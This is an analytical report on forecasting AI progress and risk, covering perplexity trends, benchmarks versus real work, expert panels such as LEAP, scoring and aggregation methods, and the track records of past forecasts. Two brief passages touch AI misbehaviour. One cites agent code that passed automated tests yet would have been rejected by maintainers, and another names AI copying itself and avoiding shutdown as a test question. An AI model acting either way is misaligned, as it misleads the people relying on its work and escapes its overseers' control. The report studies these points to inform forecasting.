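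Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common yardstick for safety standards. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity over time. The lines meet in February 2026. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, so seven months at the new rate bring as much improvement as four years at the old one.

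If computation grows steadily, a scaling law predicts a curve that flattens, so something else must have changed. One possibility is that AI is helping with research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. In that case, the steep slope would last only until the backlog was used up, and anyone who extended it to 2030 would badly overestimate capability.

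The break may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three doubts: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the test sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely. The backlog explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting acceleration, and nine months of data from one company are too little to show which is right.

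Broader measures of capability have not departed from their trends in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on this mismatch, which appears in both Epoch's index and one of METR's. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a better base model does not always produce a proportionally better finished model.

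Capability can also rise when loss does not change. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Anthropic's chief science officer also stresses this drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with published weights, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced closed models behave similarly, a perfect forecast of loss would miss about half of the progress in capability.

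### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A forecast of a language model's loss is not enough to predict which abilities the model will have. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Accuracy at arithmetic, for example, stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then jumped. The researchers called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

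Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring had created most of the jumps. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, raising that chance from 60% to 80% to 95% raises its score from 8% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, they found smooth improvement.

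This explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful. A customer making a bank transfer needs every digit to be right, and an attacker needs every step to work. The reply does offer a better procedure, which is to extrapolate the smooth score and then convert it into the all-or-nothing one.

Predicting a model's capabilities from its loss has turned out to be difficult, even for multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will pick it if the three wrong answers get 20% each, but will pick wrongly if one of them gets 50%, even though its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Researchers who studied this concluded that forecasters must also predict how probability shifts among particular wrong answers as models grow. No such procedure exists for broader abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted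 which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### From a score to an effect

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so benchmarks overrepresent the work in which AI improves fastest. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's less checkable tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

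Even in programming, AI models can pass a test without doing the job well enough. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

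In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by converting index scores into time horizons and comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the internal horizons would grow as fast as the benchmark horizons, but Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

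This evidence does not fully support his title. Four months is a short period, and real work includes tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short even if it were highly capable. Still, a government would be making a large mistake if it took a 40-hour horizon to mean that a model could do a week of any employee's work.

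Estimating effects also requires knowing who will have a capability, which depends on its cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year, so each year developers need between a half and a sixth as much computation for the same performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains amount to growth of about 1.9 times a year, near the bottom of Bengio and colleagues' range, though small models and easy tests may understate progress at the frontier.

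Over three years, training efficiency would rise 8-fold if it doubled each year and 216-fold if it grew sixfold each year. If computing prices stayed the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $12.5 million in the first case and about $460,000 in the second. Many universities and some criminal groups could afford $460,000 but not $12.5 million, so the rate of improvement affects both how many people could put such a model to good use and how many potential attackers a risk estimate should include.

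## Asking experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities

Analysts can extend a trend to estimate when AI systems will have some ability, but the trend doesn't show how likely someone is to cause a disaster with that ability, so governments often ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. It lets people weigh evidence that can't be put into a formula, such as how quickly regulators tend to react. But nobody can check a judgement line by line, as they could a calculation, and nobody will be able to check the answers to the gravest questions for decades.

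Much of the current evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The Institute surveys the same people about once a month to track how their views change, and calls each survey a wave.

### How a panel works

The organisers first have to decide who counts as an expert. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 from policy, 76 from computer science, 76 from industry and 68 from economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered, for comparison.

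Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on the expert lists took part. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. That movement tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and it has long worried about AI. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these imbalances by giving overrepresented groups less weight, which barely changed the results. But weighting can only correct for traits that the organisers have recorded. If people who find AI alarming are more likely to answer surveys about it, whatever their age or profession, the weighted figures will still be too high.

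Self-selection can be much more severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not a random sample.

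Each LEAP survey contains five or six questions. Panelists give a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, they usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. They also give written reasons. Every question has resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding the correct answer.

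Precise criteria can exclude events that readers would expect a forecast to cover. In a mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models two days after the survey closed. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The 50% therefore applies only to restrictions on initial release, not to every way a government might keep people away from a powerful model.

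Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part in LEAP, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she states 30% and 0.25 if she states 10%.

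Under a quadratic scoring rule, the expected penalty for misstating a belief is the square of the misstatement, so forecasters have little incentive to report the probabilities of rare events accurately. Someone who believes 1% and says 0.1% faces only a hundredth of the expected penalty faced by someone who believes 30% and says 21%. Yet the first error would make an estimate of the expected harm from the event ten times too small.

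### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the mean is 12.6%. A third method converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 2.9%. If the highest estimate rises from 50% to 90%, the median stays at 2%, while the log-odds figure rises to 4.4% and the mean to 20.6%.

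LEAP normally reports medians, and Murphy and colleagues cite research in which a simple median performed well in many settings. That research could only cover questions whose answers were later known. A regulator calculating an expected loss has a reason to prefer the mean, because if each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 12.6%. Using the median would make the estimated loss less than a sixth as large.

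It is safer to publish the spread of forecasts along with the median. The median expert in LEAP expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more. Across the questions on which panelists gave ranges, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

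Adding more forecasters does not always make a panel more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best programs, combined, scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a negligible gap, while all 274 programs combined scored 12 points below. A panel's accuracy therefore depends on leaving out weak forecasters, which is hard to do for AI disasters because nobody yet knows who is good at forecasting them.

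### What the panel expected in 2026

In Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

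The agreement is striking, but the question covers events of very different sizes. Many airliner crashes kill more than fifty people, while a major hurricane can cost $100 billion. A government cannot turn the 62% into an expected loss without knowing how much of it comes from the smaller events.

The Institute also asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. Panelists made conditional forecasts, meaning that they assumed a stated scenario would come true. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts, together with those for the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, were:

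| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The scenarios specify the pace of progress only up to 2030, so panelists forecasting to 2100 had to make their own assumptions about the remaining seventy years. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario.

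The experts' cybercrime forecasts seem low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses roughly doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Two more doublings at that rate would bring losses to about $84 billion in 2031, above the experts' median forecast even for rapid progress. But the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress was rapid.

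Expectations of AI's overall importance have risen slightly. In the first LEAP survey, in mid-2025, experts and superforecasters predicted where AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of 264 participants who answered then and again in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and because the same people answered both times, these rises don't come from a change in who took part. Some forecasts changed more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

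### Why the gap between scenarios is not an effect

When panelists assume rapid progress, they also revise their beliefs about what might have caused it, such as fierce competition or weak regulation, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. The forecasts in the table therefore do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 10% to 2%.

Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out competitive or cautious. In a competitive world, rapid progress has a 90% chance and catastrophe an 11% chance. In a cautious world, the figures are 10% and 1%. Within each world, the speed of progress makes no difference at all to the risk. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid will infer that the world is probably competitive, and one who learns that it was slow will infer the opposite:

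risk if progress is rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

risk if progress is slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These match the panel's figures for 2100, yet in this example slowing AI down would save nobody.

The real gap between the two scenarios is probably partly causal, since optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The gap could even understate the effect of faster progress, if some panelists think governments would tolerate rapid progress only once AI had proved safe. But the cybercrime forecasts suggest that part of the gap reflects what panelists inferred from the scenarios. The forecasts differ by $6 billion for 2026 itself, which was nearly half over when the panel answered, and AI progress in the remaining months could hardly account for all of that. The same caution applies to the benefits that panelists forecast under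 these scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the problem. A bad economy may bring the opposition to power and then persist, so the opposition did not necessarily cause a slump that follows its win. One remedy is to ask for a forecast under every combination of background conditions, then compare cases that differ only in the condition being studied. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

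AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The Institute is now having them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study whether they can isolate causes. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what happens. A good result would not guarantee success outside the game, where forecasters may fail to list the condition that matters most.

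### How wording moves the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Each participant received one of three similar questions about extinction. The 1,321 people who estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 661 who estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause either outcome gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

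Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Perhaps it was higher because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling of the median somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people favour round numbers and a slight change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only about a fifth.

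The format of the answer can greatly change the probabilities people give. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. At least one of these formats, and perhaps both, produces estimates that no government should use.

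Two panels can seem to disagree more than they do when they define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, if governments and companies carried on as usual. LEAP's median expert gave between 0.08% and 1% for a catastrophe by 2030. But the Delphi study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than LEAP's, which was the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

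Survey organisers can misread their own question. In LEAP's first survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability.

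A panelist might think rapid progress has a 10% chance. If she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose it mistakenly if it does not, her expected share of votes is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. That is more than twice her probability of rapid progress. The Institute accepted the objection and corrected its report, which now presents 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the data, because some panelists had probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster has admitted doing so.

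Readers also disagreed about what the scenarios meant, so panelists who give the same probability may be picturing different things. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was absurdly fast for a "slow" scenario, while some respondents thought it had already happened.

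The Forecasting Research Institute worded a later question more carefully. In Wave 8, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree and, if it does, 2050 as the median year. Because that date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%.

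### Questions that resolve too late

The Institute had a good reason to ask about panelists' votes in 2030. The organisers can at least score the result of a vote, whereas they cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, and a forecaster has little to gain from a question about 2100.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say now, so their forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known. If they expect that group to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Some earned money for accuracy and others for matching the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. Those paid for matching were slightly less accurate, but the difference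 was not statistically significant, and they took as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. However, the experiment used questions with verifiable answers, and superforecasters have a track record on those but not on extinction. A forecaster who believes that superforecasters share a blind spot about extinction will score better by copying it than by pointing it out.

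Short-term indicators offer a different way round the problem. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with a method for finding questions that resolve soon and would change people's minds about a distant risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will pass a certain danger sign by 2030. If passing it would raise her estimate to 30%, then not passing it must lower the estimate to 5%, because the two must average out to what she believes now:

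0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The answer would change her estimate by eight percentage points on average, so the question is worth asking. If her estimate would stay near 10% whatever the answer, the question would be useless for this purpose.

### Disagreement that outlasts debate

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether panel members converge when they have enough time to argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

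After months of this, the groups still disagreed widely. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters left before the end, which may have affected the result.

The following spring the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%,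 and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. Both sides expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

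The two groups' numbers reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, partly through referrals from the funder's staff, so the persistence of the gap is more informative than its size, which is weak evidence about experts in general.

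The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, since they wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a negative finding would reassure the worried group. But the participants' own estimates implied that resolving this kind of question would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, hardly mattered to either side.

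Combining the two final medians does not help much, because the result depends heavily on the formula: their mean is 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. Giving more weight to the group that forecasts better would be an improvement, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

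## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Some shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be scored, although forecasts about 2100 cannot. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 that had resolved, which covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Events since then also allow a first check of LEAP's forecasts.

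### The 2022 tournament

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

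Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI. The forecasters may have given too little weight to the fact that hydrogen plants need sites, finance and years of construction, while a better language model needs mainly computing power and data.

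Across all 38 questions, both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formulas, since many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula would have missed the olympiad result completely.

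Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster into roughly the top sixth. But the medians were still no more accurate than extrapolating past trends. A government with good data on some quantity should therefore extrapolate the trend before paying for a panel of forecasters, and then ask the panel mainly what might disrupt the trend.

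The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The experts' better record on AI is a weak reason to prefer their 12% chance of an AI catastrophe to the superforecasters' 2%, because the dispute in the later adversarial collaboration was over what powerful AI would do to the world, and benchmark scores don't settle that.

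### Two Millennium problems in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Six were still open in August and September 2025, when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

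OpenAI announced a solution to one of them a year later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed. Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent programs checked it, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in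 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The experts' error was in the timing. If the median expert's probability rose evenly from 20% at the end of 2030 to 60% at the end of 2040, it would pass 50% in the middle of 2038, almost twelve years after OpenAI's announcement. The 60% for 2040 was not itself a mistake, since an event that happens early has also happened by 2040.

Panelists who gave low probabilities wrote that these problems require deep conceptual breakthroughs, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. His claim turned out to be a better guide than the historical rate, although a different company solved one first. Insiders can be surprised too. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about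 Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described the Riemann hypothesis as an "unreasonable challenge" that Claude had tried and failed to meet. Alpöge released the proof just over three months later.

Some of the panel's caution came from the rules for resolving the question. LEAP relies on the Clay Institute to decide whether a problem has been solved, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If LEAP applies the rules as he read them, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and his 2% will score very well, even though AI helped to solve two of the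 problems in 2026.

A government would therefore have been wrong to read the panel's 10% as a judgement of what AI could do by 2027. The waiting period explains less of the 20% for 2030, because a solution published as late as 2028 could still count.

### Time horizons and virology

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Less than three weeks later, with the survey still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged.

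METR's November results put the leading models' time horizon at about 40 hours, measured at a 50% success rate. The experts' forecast would be right only if the horizon at an 80% success rate were about a twelfth as long. In November, the length of tasks models can finish was reported to be doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours in October 2026 and will end the year near 14 hours, four times the forecast. The median expert had expected models to pass eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

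An error about biology matters more for safety. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of them expected this in about 2030, but a model had already done it in early 2025. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% without AI that could do this and 1.5% with it. Correcting the date alone would have raised their estimate of the current risk fivefold.

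The usual caution about conditional forecasts applies to that figure, and a good score on a written test doesn't establish how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Still, a government that had planned around 2030 would have considered safeguards about five years late.

### Whether forecasts of impact run too high

These cases suggest raising forecasts of AI's capabilities. Some people would also lower forecasts of its effects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

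Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a test, since it scores one group of people on both kinds of question. The 421 participants in the survey, run by a project called AI Digest, were mostly its followers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
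|---|---|---|---|
| Score on hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Score on very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Score on machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| Score on repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
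| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

The benchmark forecasts tended only slightly to be too low. They looked just one year ahead, and many participants extended recent trends. Epoch AI suspects that the largest of the five errors, on hacking, arose partly because participants did not extend the recent trend. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, which fits the tournament's finding that short-run accuracy is a poor guide to long-run views.

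Even this enthusiastic group expected little more than half the revenue that the companies achieved, which clearly contradicts the idea that forecasts of impact are too high. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion. But even from the true figure, threefold growth, at the upper end of what many assumed, would have brought revenue to only about $19 billion. Revenue measures what customers pay, and they may gain much more or much less than that.

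The group was also too optimistic about safety. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Because the rating describes a danger the models pose, this error was another underestimate of capability.

The best evidence for exaggerated impact comes from famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Three of the four concerned impact: radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code and AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth concerned capability, predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, several of them from heads of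 AI companies with products to sell. Its record is a reason to discount such claims, but it is little evidence about the errors of careful forecasters. Some of the predictions marked wrong may also come true later.

Driverless taxis will provide a better test. They made an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, a 27-fold increase. Mayland forecast 2.2%, roughly a doubling each year. He argues that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies must deal with regulations city by city.

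The evidence therefore only half supports the rule that forecasts are too low on capability and too high on impact. The errors seem to depend more on what has to happen before a forecast comes true. Forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which need construction, and too pessimistic about subscriptions to AI services, which a customer can buy in a minute. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it suggests that a regulator should consider the obstacles to each effect rather than lower every forecast of impact by the same amount.

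### Why small probabilities can hardly be checked

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Groups of forecasters are well calibrated on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

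Checking calibration requires many events, and for disasters there are too few. Suppose two forecasters consider the same 300 independent disasters. One gives each a 0.1% chance and the other gives each 1%. None of them happens. The first forecaster's probabilities made this outcome 74% likely, and the second's made it 4.9% likely:

0.999^300 / 0.99^300 = 0.741 / 0.049 ≈ 15

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent disasters a 0.1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 1% chance. If none happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 15 to 1. If just one happens, that falls to 1.5 to 1, which is hardly evidence. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% equally well would take about 3,000 disasters that did not happen.

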